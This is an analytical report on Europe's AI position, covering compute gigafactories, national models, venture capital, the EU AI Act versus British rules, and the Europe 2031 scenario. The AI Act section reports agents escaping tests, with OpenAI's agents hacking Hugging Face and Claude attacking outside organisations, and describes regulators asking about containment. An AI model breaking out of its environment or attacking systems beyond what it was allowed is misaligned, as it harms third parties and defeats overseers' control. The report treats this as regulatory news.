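The large sites kept the December deadline. Portugal prepared a bid for Sines, a port with undersea cables and good power supplies, and set aside up to €200 million for computing time. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) quotes the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce as saying that bureaucracy worried German investors. In Germany, Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos left a consortium led by the construction group Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026).

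Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for bidding because he thought the tender promised too little use of the site (Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*). His company has sold out its AI data centre in Munich and is doubling the number of chips there for nearly €250 million. But the Munich site will have 20 megawatts, while a large gigafactory needs 150, and Höttges is not convinced that he could fill a site that big.

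Some companies are still joining. In November, Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud company Verda, the energy-storage company Skeleton and Britain's Nscale announced a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nscale was OpenAI's partner in the paused Stargate UK project. British companies can take part in bids, but the data centres must be in the EU.

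EuroHPC JU expects to choose winners in early 2027 and to have the first sites running within 18 months of signing contracts (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The first sites would therefore probably open in 2028.

### One gigafactory divided among its users

Suppose a large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents costs €5 billion, of which €4 billion is for computing equipment. The EU can pay 17% of the equipment cost, or €680 million, and national governments pay the same. Spread evenly over five years, their combined contribution is €272 million a year. At €2 per chip-hour, that buys 136 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 15,500 chips continuously.

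Governments would pay the equivalent of about a third of the equipment cost but get less than a sixth of the chips. The hourly price also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and the operator's profit.

The next table gives estimates of the largest training run each share of the site could support in 90 days under the initial 60/40 split. The estimates are based on an H100 performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run using 35% of that.

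| Share of the site | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and developers, public time | 9,300 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Administrations and small firms, public time | 6,200 | – |
| Commercial customers | 84,500 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Whole site | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

If Europe's researchers devoted all their computing time at this site to one project for three months, they could train a model with about one and a half times the compute of Mistral's Large 4. That would be a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, a leading model of late 2026 needed around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as much as the researchers would have.

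They are also unlikely to get all those chips at once. EuroHPC asks operators to provide a single block of chips for very large public training runs, but only as far as possible and by mutual agreement, and the operator will have paying customers on the same machines. A commercial lab that rented the whole site could use much more compute in a single run, but still only about 5% of the estimated compute of that leading model.

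The gigafactories would be more useful for work that does not require a frontier lab. Universities could train medium-sized models and repeat each other's experiments, and hospitals could run open-weight models on machines subject to European law. These uses are good reasons to build the sites.

### The Domyn consortium

The EU also wants a model of its own. A consortium of European companies led by Domyn was training one in October, according to a Politico report summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha. The consortium intends to make the model available throughout Europe and to cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius, has mostly built AI for banks and other regulated businesses.

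The project matches the aims of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a Commission competition to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. The prize is time on EuroHPC's supercomputers. If Domyn's consortium is building a model of the minimum size, that model will have less than half as many parameters as Large 4. The consortium appears not to have published test results or a release date.

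The available public machines limit what the consortium can achieve. Running all of JUPITER for a year would provide about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, half the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and climate scientists, physicists and other AI projects also use the machine. With a tenth of JUPITER for a year, the consortium could train a model with roughly one and a half times the compute of Large 4.

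A model like that could still be worth having, because American companies have little commercial reason to make their models excellent in Maltese or Estonian, and a ministry may prefer reliable answers in its own language to a higher score in mathematics. But the consortium has to compete with Mistral, which already sells open-weight models, and with free Chinese models. To attract users outside government, its model will need to be clearly better than these in the languages they handle badly.

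### Thirty-five national models

Several European countries have also built their own language models or are building them. Poland has PLLuM, Spain has ALIA, the Netherlands is building GPT-NL, and Bulgaria has BgGPT, which adapts an American open-weight model. Kostanic (2026) puts the total at 35 national models and says none are competitive. Piotr Sankowski, the director of a Polish AI institute, told her that national silos and duplicated research are holding Europe back.

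The count of 35 depends on what qualifies as a national model, and many of the models counted were never meant to rival ChatGPT. A small model that writes good Bulgarian and runs cheaply in a government office can be a success. Sankowski's complaint is more convincing about frontier models, because a single training run for a large model takes far more compute than any of these projects has. If 35 countries shared the compute that Mistral used for Large 4, each would have about 5 × 10²³ operations, only slightly more than OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in 2020.

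Merging the projects would avoid some duplicated work in collecting text and building software. It would not by itself produce a frontier lab, because the 35 budgets combined are far less than a leading American company spends. Governments would have to add a great deal of money, and each would have to accept that most of it might go to researchers in another country.

Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped competing with the leading AI labs despite the support of a large country. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple engineer, co-founded the company in Heidelberg in 2019 to build large language models, and German politicians came to see it as the national answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of this money was for research or future orders, and only a minority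 was invested in the company's shares.

Less than a year later, Andrulis said having a European language model was not enough for a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and public offices use AI models, including those of other developers. Its own models had fallen behind, and its reputable backers and good access to German ministries gave customers no reason to buy them. Mistral also turned to services for businesses but kept raising money for larger models.

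### The gap in late-stage capital

The Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to help companies raise the large sums that European investors often can't provide. A start-up can usually find a few million euros at home, but when it needs several hundred million, it often has to turn to American funds, and it may then move its headquarters to suit them. About 30% of Europe's "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States, according to *AI Preparedness* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

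The Commission announced the fund in 2025 and set a target of about €5 billion. The first investors to come forward included the insurer Allianz, the Dutch pension manager APG, the Danish investment company Novo Holdings and Sweden's Wallenberg family. The Commission contributes public money, but professional managers choose the investments. The fund has co-led Mistral's €3 billion funding round.

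Pension savings explain much of the gap. In 2022 EU pension funds held assets equal to 32% of the EU's economic output, compared with 142% in the United States and 100% in Britain. CFG adds that EU funds put only 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, against 1.9% in America. The EU economy was about €16 trillion, so these shares imply that its pension funds had less than €1 billion in venture capital. At the American rate, the same assets would have included about €97 billion of venture capital.

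A €5 billion fund is therefore large by European standards but far smaller than the potential gain from changing how pension funds invest. CFG recommends common rules for Europe's capital markets, which it rates as very urgent but politically unlikely. Governments would have to harmonise insolvency and supervision laws that they have kept national for decades. Pension managers also have good reason to be careful, since most start-ups fail and the money belongs to pensioners.

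### The54 and the next EU budget

In their October letter, The54's signatories asked for simpler rules, help for growing companies, more public investment in AI, new research institutes, and a competitiveness strategy that heads of government would review. The signatories include Yann LeCun of AMI Labs and the Nobel laureate economist Philippe Aghion.

Their most urgent demand is for a dedicated AI allocation in two parts of the 2028–2034 budget, the European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". They do not name a sum. In 2025 the Commission proposed roughly €50 billion for digital technology within the competitiveness fund, but AI would have to share that with areas such as chips and telecoms networks.

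Most of the money in the gigafactory plan is private investment that has yet to arrive, so the letter is too generous when it credits the EU with "allocating tens of billions of euros". The signatories also overstate their deadline when they warn that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". The EU's original 2021–2027 budget did not include the gigafactories, yet the EU found €1 billion for them in the last years of that period. Adding a much larger sum halfway through would be harder, since all 27 governments normally have to agree to raise the budget's limits.

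The institutes proposed by the signatories would have long-term funding from both the EU and its member states, independent scientific leadership and guaranteed computing power. They would be modelled on the ELLIS network, which already links AI research institutes across Europe. The proposal addresses a weakness in the gigafactory plan, which funds machines but not the people who would use them to build a frontier model. Pay would remain a problem because no public institute could offer many researchers what OpenAI pays in London.

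### The case for publicly built open models

Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev, who work at two of Germany's Helmholtz research centres, want Europe to build frontier models and publish them openly. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open*, they respond to people who think downloading American and Chinese models is enough.

They first argue that access could end. A company decides with each new model whether to publish the model's weights, and its government can intervene. Europe could keep the models it had already downloaded, but there is no evidence that anyone can adapt an old model to match the next generation.

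On safety, Cyron and Jitsev argue that a model's behaviour depends on its training data and methods, which are extremely hard to work out from the weights. Banks and ministries will soon rely heavily on these systems, and the pair think Europe can assess them properly only if some of its own people have built frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample because it has found important weaknesses in models it did not build, although it recruits people who gained their expertise in the large labs.

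They also expect the builders to see new uses first and to decide when everyone else gets them. This argument, like the one about access, holds only if the model is close to the frontier. The safety argument holds even if the model is far behind, because a team can study a smaller model to learn how training shapes behaviour. If Europe can afford only a smaller model, publishing its data and training records would be more valuable than adding another set of weights to the many already available.

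Jitsev's employer, the research centre in Jülich, runs JUPITER, so the centre would benefit from a public programme. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen is less convinced that Europe must build the technology itself. Guancha quotes her as saying that Europeans can gain the most from it without developing it.

### A CERN for AI

Europe could fund a public frontier model by putting its money into a single research centre. CFG proposes a "CERN for AI", run jointly by several governments, with enough computing power to train frontier models and study their safety. It would also work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN when she announced them in February 2025, but the programme is spread over many sites.

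CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none could afford the largest machines alone. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Scientists from all the member countries share one 27-kilometre accelerator and publish what they find.

Sharing results is easier at CERN than it would be at an AI lab. A discovery about the Higgs boson has no immediate commercial value, so members lose nothing by publishing it. CERN's founding agreement also rules out military work. The weights of a frontier model would be worth billions and could help an army or a criminal break into computer networks. The lab's members would have to decide who owned the weights, whether to publish them, which companies could sell services based on them and whether any member's armed forces could use them. CFG wants a lab that trains "sovereign"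 models, but France and Ireland, for example, could disagree strongly about defence.

AI research also moves faster than particle physics. Physicists planned CERN's main accelerator over many years and will use it for decades. An AI lab has to replace its chips every few years and may need to change its plans within weeks. Physicists who want to use the accelerator also have nowhere else to go, but OpenAI could hire the AI centre's best people at any time.

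Governments also have little physical need to share a facility. A particle accelerator has to be built as one machine, but seven countries can each run AI models in their own data centre. Each gets construction work, tax revenue and a machine it can control in a crisis. France has promised €100 million of purchases for a gigafactory in France, which a minister can defend to voters more easily than the same payment for a site in Spain. EuroHPC JU told bidders that governments must tie their support to one host country.

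Dividing the chips among sites hampers the training of frontier models more than any other task. If all 600,000 planned chips were in one place, a 90-day training run could use about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as on one large site and three times the estimate for Grok 4. That is still only about a third of the estimate for a leading model of late 2026, and the site would need about 930 megawatts from one part of the grid. Governments could avoid part of that difficulty by building national sites for running models and one shared site for training them, but they would first have to agree on which country gets the shared site.

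## The EU AI Act and Britain's lighter rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, binds any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company trains it. Britain has no law of this kind. The evidence points mostly to causes other than regulation for Europe's shortage of frontier labs, though many founders and politicians blame regulation and expect London to gain from Britain's lighter rules.

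### What the Act requires

The duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The company that puts such a model on the market under its own name, called the provider, has four main duties:

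- It must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the authorities this documentation on request.
- It must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
- It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to recognise owners who have opted out of AI training.
- It must publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk", or risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers. The risks include help with biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI that escapes human control,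 according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025, or by another means the Commission accepts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but it still has to obey the Act.

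Developers who publish a model under a free licence and do not charge for it are exempt from the documentation requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and a data summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer who adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. Bulgaria's BgGPT probably took much less than a third.

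The Act also excludes models built only for scientific research, and all research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product, would therefore have no duties as a model provider today even if it moved to Paris.

### Which European labs cross the threshold

When lawmakers settled on 10²⁵ operations in 2023, very few models exceeded it. Training a leading model of late 2026 probably takes about 500 times as many operations, so labs well behind the frontier can now cross the threshold too. Reaching it costs only about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. An H100 chip running at 35% of its full speed does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take 7.9 million chip-hours.

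Mistral's Large 4 is probably over the line. The estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for its training assumes that the chips ran at 35% of full speed, and they would have had to run at about 20% or less to stay under the threshold. Another common estimate, which allows six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, gives a less certain answer:

6 × 49 billion × tokens = 10²⁵, so tokens ≈ 34 trillion

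Developers of large open-weight models have trained them on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so the compute for Large 4's main training run could be above or below the Act's threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, because the Act counts all the compute used in training.

| Lab or project | Estimated operations | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, current Gemini models | far above 10²⁵ | Full duties, which fall on Google |
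| Mistral, Large 4 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Probably full duties |
| Domyn consortium, with a tenth of JUPITER for a year | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Full duties on release |
| Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs | no model on sale | None yet |

Ineffable and AMI might escape these duties even after they release a model, because an agent trained in simulated worlds or a model that predicts physical events may not generate language, images or video. But the Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of tasks, and both companies hope to build models that can.

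A provider over the threshold can also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Mistral could cite Large 4's low score on the Artificial Analysis index, but that would be awkward because it markets the model as the technology frontier. The Commission could answer that Large 4 is strong in cyber security and that Mistral cannot recall the weights.

### The Commission's powers and its first cases

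These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral reaches its revenue target of €1 billion, it could be fined up to €30 million. OpenAI's revenue was more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, which would put its maximum above $600 million. For most breaches of the Act, small companies face the lower of the two limits, but the amended article on general-purpose models, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains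 no such relief. A new lab with no revenue could therefore in theory be fined €15 million, though fines must be proportionate.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also tell the company to switch off logging so that it cannot see what they are testing. In an emergency, if the Commission finds initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings. European customers could then lose a model almost as suddenly as they lost Fable 5 in June, though the company could challenge the decision in court.

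The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Earlier that year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission can also call on outside experts, including a scientific panel of 60.

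The Act's first important cases concern agents that broke out of tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led work on the Act, complaining that the EU learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, but does not mention hacking.

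OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether the labs run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

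The companies' best defence is the research exemption, which some lawyers argue puts tests like these outside the Act. But it covers only testing before a model goes on the market, so the defence is weaker for any model already on sale. The duty to assess risks also covers those that "stem from the development" of a model, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

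If the exemption protects the companies, the EU will have rules for selling dangerous models but much weaker rules for the period when labs first find out what those models can do. Settling whether it does will take time. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine.

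### What the EU has delayed

The EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, until August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

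The Omnibus gives hospitals, banks and their software suppliers more time to comply but does not postpone the duties on frontier models, so it may help a lab's customers more than the lab. It also simplifies supervision for the labs, because the AI Office now has sole responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). OpenAI therefore deals mainly with Brussels over ChatGPT, as Mistral does over its assistant, instead of with regulators in 27 countries.

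### What Britain has instead

No British law requires a company to test a frontier model before release, or to tell the government that one has escaped. Existing regulators apply general laws to AI within their own fields. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which is still close to the EU's. Ofcom enforces online safety law, and the Competition and Markets Authority deals with competition.

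Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill several times, partly to stay close to the Trump administration and attract investment. They appear never to have introduced it.

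Britain therefore relies on the labs' cooperation. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, several of them promised to publish safety policies, and they let the AI Security Institute test many of their models. The institute cannot require labs to submit models, though it has far more experience of testing than the Commission's new unit. The EU has stronger legal powers, but they apply only when a company puts a model on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so the Act gave the Commission little power over the model.

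| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training-data summary | Required | Not required |
| Safety testing and incident reports | Required above 10²⁵ operations | Voluntary |
| Government access to models | Commission can demand it | By agreement |
| Commercial training on copyrighted works | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Usually needs permission |
| Largest fine under a law on AI models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No such law |

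Copyright is the one area where British rules are stricter. Since 2014, researchers in Britain have been able to copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial purposes. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system much like the EU's. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against it, and the House of Lords held up a data bill for months over the issue. As a compromise, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on the options. In March 2026 they said they no longer preferred the opt-out, but they did not replace it with another reform. A company that wants to train commercial models in Britain still has to get licences or take a legal risk.

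A London lab can avoid much of that risk by training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, a point Getty was later allowed to appeal. British copyright law therefore discourages companies from putting training computers in Britain but does little to stop them from employing researchers there. In April, for example, OpenAI leased an office in London but paused Stargate UK, apparently in part over copyright.

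### Whether regulation keeps labs away

Suppose one lab is in Paris and another in London, and both sell a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations to German companies. They have the same duties under the Act, except that the London lab must also appoint a representative in the EU because it is based outside it. Neither lab has any of these duties before its first release. The London lab can avoid the Act by not selling in the EU, a market of about 450 million people, so moving to London helps only a company that can do without European customers.

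If a lab employed 20 people to comply with the Act at €250,000 each, it would pay €5 million a year. That would be 0.5% of what Mistral planned to spend on research and development in 2026, and about 0.03% of OpenAI's revenue. Both shares are small, though the burden on Mistral is heavier, and a well-run lab would do some of the testing the Act requires anyway. Legal uncertainty may cost more. Founders cannot know how the Commission will interpret "systemic risk" or the research exemption until it has decided a few cases, and investors dislike risks when they cannot estimate the cost.

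Some AI products have reached the EU late, sometimes after Britain. Google launched Bard, the forerunner of the Gemini app, in Britain and America in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Meta's assistant reached Britain in October 2024 and the EU five months later, also because of data protection. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases show that European regulation as a whole has delayed products, but they are poor evidence against the AI Act because they all happened before its duties for models began in August 2025. They also concern where companies sell products rather than where they do research, and Meta kept its research lab in Paris throughout.

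Companies seldom name the Act when they explain where they build. OpenAI blamed energy prices and regulation when it paused its project in Britain, which has no AI Act. Deutsche Telekom doubted that a gigafactory would attract enough customers. Meta did criticise the EU's code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty. Such statements are weak evidence either way, because companies flatter governments that help them and complain about rules they hope to change.

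Labs' decisions about where to open are better evidence of the Act's effect. OpenAI announced its Dublin expansion in October 2026, the same month the Commission was questioning it under the Act. LeCun founded AMI Labs in Paris after the model duties had come into force. London and Zurich, the strongest research centres in Europe, are both outside the EU, but this is weak support for the critics because DeepMind started in London in 2010 and Google opened its Zurich office in 2004, long before anyone proposed the Act.

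Countries with lighter rules have not done better at producing their own frontier labs. Britain, Canada and Japan all have excellent researchers and no strict law on general-purpose models, but none has a domestically owned company with a model as good as Mistral's. Mistral has also not obviously fallen further behind the frontier since December 2023, which was before the Act became law.

Other causes are easier to connect to the gap, above all Europe's shortages of venture capital and compute. Even a complete exemption from the Act would not have given Mistral more chips. Energy prices affect where companies put data centres, and they favour France over Britain even though France has the stricter AI rules.

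Employment law in France and Germany gives large companies more reason to avoid risky projects, because closing a failed one usually requires consulting staff representatives and may require paying large settlements. This discourages established companies more than new labs, which are mostly trying to hire. It may help explain why no European industrial group has built its own version of Google DeepMind.

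This evidence doesn't prove that the Act is harmless, because there is no record of labs that people decided not to found, and enforcement is only four months old. But if the Act were the main obstacle, more founders should have moved from Paris to London, and British companies should be ahead of French ones in general-purpose models, and neither has happened.

### Mistral's change of position

Mistral, which had the strongest reason to complain, argued in 2023 that lawmakers should regulate products that use AI instead of the models underneath. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, argued the same. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The final compromise in December kept binding duties, but the heaviest applied only to models trained with more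 than 10²⁵ operations, which probably excluded everything Mistral had released by then.

Some members of the European Parliament felt misled the following February, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft after presenting itself as Europe's independent alternative. In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A week later, Mistral said it would sign the code of practice. It has since complied with the Act's rules for models while supporting simpler rules, and it advertises European law as an advantage of its service. Other companies may reasonably conclude that a European lab can operate under the Act, even if it would have preferred a weaker law.

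### Rules as a source of demand and influence

Supporters of the Act expect it to help European suppliers. A bank that must explain its AI to a regulator may prefer a developer that documents its models well and answers to the same authorities. There is little evidence of this so far. Mistral sells mainly in Europe, but its customers mostly want data privacy and secure access, which they would want even without the Act. Ecosia, the search engine that left Mistral, met its own requirements with Chinese models on European servers.

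Strict enforcement of the AI Act could lead some European companies to choose a French model over a Chinese one to avoid trouble with compliance, even if the French model is somewhat worse. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market, so Chinese developers have the same duties as Mistral. If a developer explicitly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into its own product can become responsible for the model's compliance, and would then need documents that only the Chinese developer has. The Commission appears not to have brought a case of this kind.

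The Act has given Europe more influence over American labs than over its own market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted a European code for their most advanced models, and the Commission can make them answer questions that they could previously ignore. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that in September the Commission confirmed its first requests to selected developers, on cyber security, safety and copyright. Britain can ask the same questions but has no comparable penalty for a company that declines to answer.

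This influence has so far produced documents and commitments, but the Commission has not yet fined a lab under these rules or publicly forced one to change how it tests its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have other reasons to improve containment, including a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, so if they do improve it, it will be hard to tell how much the Commission contributed. The Commission cannot make a company sell a model in Europe, and the US government can forbid the company from selling it there.

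## The Europe 2031 scenario and the dispute over building, adopting or bargaining

*Europe 2031*, by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and colleagues, is a fictional account of how Europe loses its independence because of AI. It came out on 11 June 2026, the day before the US order that suspended two Anthropic models, and people in Brussels were soon discussing it widely, as Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. Its seven authors think Europe has probably lost the contest in large language models. They want it to host far more AI compute, in partnership with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to American models. Other Europeans want to build frontier models, concentrate on using foreign ones, trade industrial know-how for access, keep the ability to build a model in reserve, or leave the race.

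### How Europe declines in the scenario

Europe 2031 follows Caroline Dubois, a Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously, and Christian Vogt, a German founder in San Francisco. Apart from these two characters, it presents everything up to June 2026 as fact. Later events are fictional, as are the three main companies, Atlas (American), Helios (European) and Zimo (Chinese).

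- **September 2026:** France and Germany promise European frontier AI. The Commission proposes that critical public services run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032.
- **June 2027:** Zimo publishes a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Criminals lock hospitals and universities out of their own systems, and the agencies that had bought only European AI suffer most. The United States and China then both restrict the publication of frontier weights.
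- **May 2028:** Washington forces the Dutch company ASML to stop selling its older chipmaking machines to China. Europe gets nothing in return.
- **April 2029:** Chips are so scarce that Washington rations AI by country. About 100 countries, including most of Europe, may together buy no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. Europeans were already using almost that much, so their supply roughly halves.
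- **2030:** European firms lose to better-equipped rivals, American companies buy up carmakers and toolmakers, and France and southern Europe slide into a debt crisis.
- **March 2031:** Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut off all American AI if Europe refuses.

This decline depends on four premises. AI changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but within years. The leading labs stay ahead because their own models speed up their research. Europe can't replace those models with its own or with open-weight ones. And compute becomes so scarce that American companies can lose European customers without losing revenue.

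Europe 2031's *About* (2026) describes the story as "not meant to be a prediction" but plausible enough to take very seriously. Its authors took no money from the AI industry, although one works part-time at Google DeepMind and another is a partner in a venture capital fund.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute | Estimates, close to those of other analysts |
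| World capacity grows from 30 GW to about 370 GW by 2031 | Past growth, with an assumed slowdown |
| Europe has about 21 GW by 2031 | Announced projects, most of which the authors assume will go ahead |
| AI research by AI widens the American lead | Real use of AI inside the labs, but an assumed size of effect |
| The United States and China restrict open weights | Assumption |
| Washington rations AI by country | Assumption, though it has long restricted chip exports |
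| Weaker access ruins Europe's economy | Assumption |

The compute figures have the most evidence behind them. Europe 2031 assumes that growth in world compute capacity will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. As a check, it estimates that ASML's most advanced machines could in theory produce at least 780 gigawatts' worth of AI chips by then, half of which would be enough for the forecast.

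The European figures are less certain. If the world had 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and capacity grows 2.2-fold that year, the total will reach 66 gigawatts. Europe's expected 2 gigawatts would then be 3% of the total instead of 5%. Either Europe is starting from a lower base than the usual estimate implies, or the authors' list of sites is incomplete, which they admit is possible. AI World, which keeps a separate count, finds that ten projects make up more than half of Europe's planned capacity, so a few cancellations would change the forecast considerably.

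Schaefer points out that Europe 2031 does not have Washington block a frontier model until 2029, and Washington did so within days. But the June order supports the scenario less than the timing suggests, because Washington acted over a security worry and withdrew the controls in under three weeks, whereas the rationing in the scenario comes from a chip shortage and lasts for years.

Another part of the scenario now looks wrong. In the June 2026 chapter, Christian expects Mistral to sell itself or turn to consulting, and calls this the end of European frontier AI. Mistral raised €3 billion three months later, and its next model was strongest in cyber security, the field in which Helios fails its customers.

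### Compute in exchange for access

*Europe 2031* calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. It forecasts that this share would be about 56 gigawatts, so Europe would have to almost double its capacity every year for five years. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calculates that this capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

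American cloud companies would do much of the building. Europe 2031 argues that they have the money but lack speed. Europe could offer them special zones where permits take three months instead of two years, and old power stations that already have a grid connection. In return, Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) calls for the infrastructure to stay under European jurisdiction and for Europe to get guaranteed access to frontier AI. It also proposes that France, Germany and the Netherlands bargain together with other "middle powers", countries with real economic or technical weight but no leading lab, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

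Juijn told Schaefer that, in the worst case, Europe could hold Washington to its side of the bargain by cutting the power to American data centres on European soil. But European customers would be the first to go offline, because 15% to 20% of world compute would be enough to serve most of them, according to the scenario's epilogue. American companies would also lose the use of expensive chips, which might make Washington hesitate to break the bargain. The threat would have made no difference in June, however, when Anthropic disabled its models regardless of where the servers were.

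Kaltheuner finds the guarantee unconvincing because in the scenario Washington rations AI as a routine response to scarcity, and a promise is worth little if it holds only while it is easy to keep. She adds that the proposed allies would be competing with Europe for the same chips. The Commission has similar doubts. In its data-centre proposal, quoted in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), it notes that the "sovereign" services American cloud companies sell in Europe don't remove the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption.

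Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power to the partnership, but that this is no longer feasible and a European cloud industry will take time to build. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, replies in Schaefer's article that spending public money this way would create a false sense of security. He would invest it in Europe's strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

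European governments would gain more from the sites if they could take them over in a crisis and run other models there. Kaltheuner accepts that the hardware could in principle run any large model. Europe would then need a good model of its own, or an open-weight one.

### Mensch's case for building

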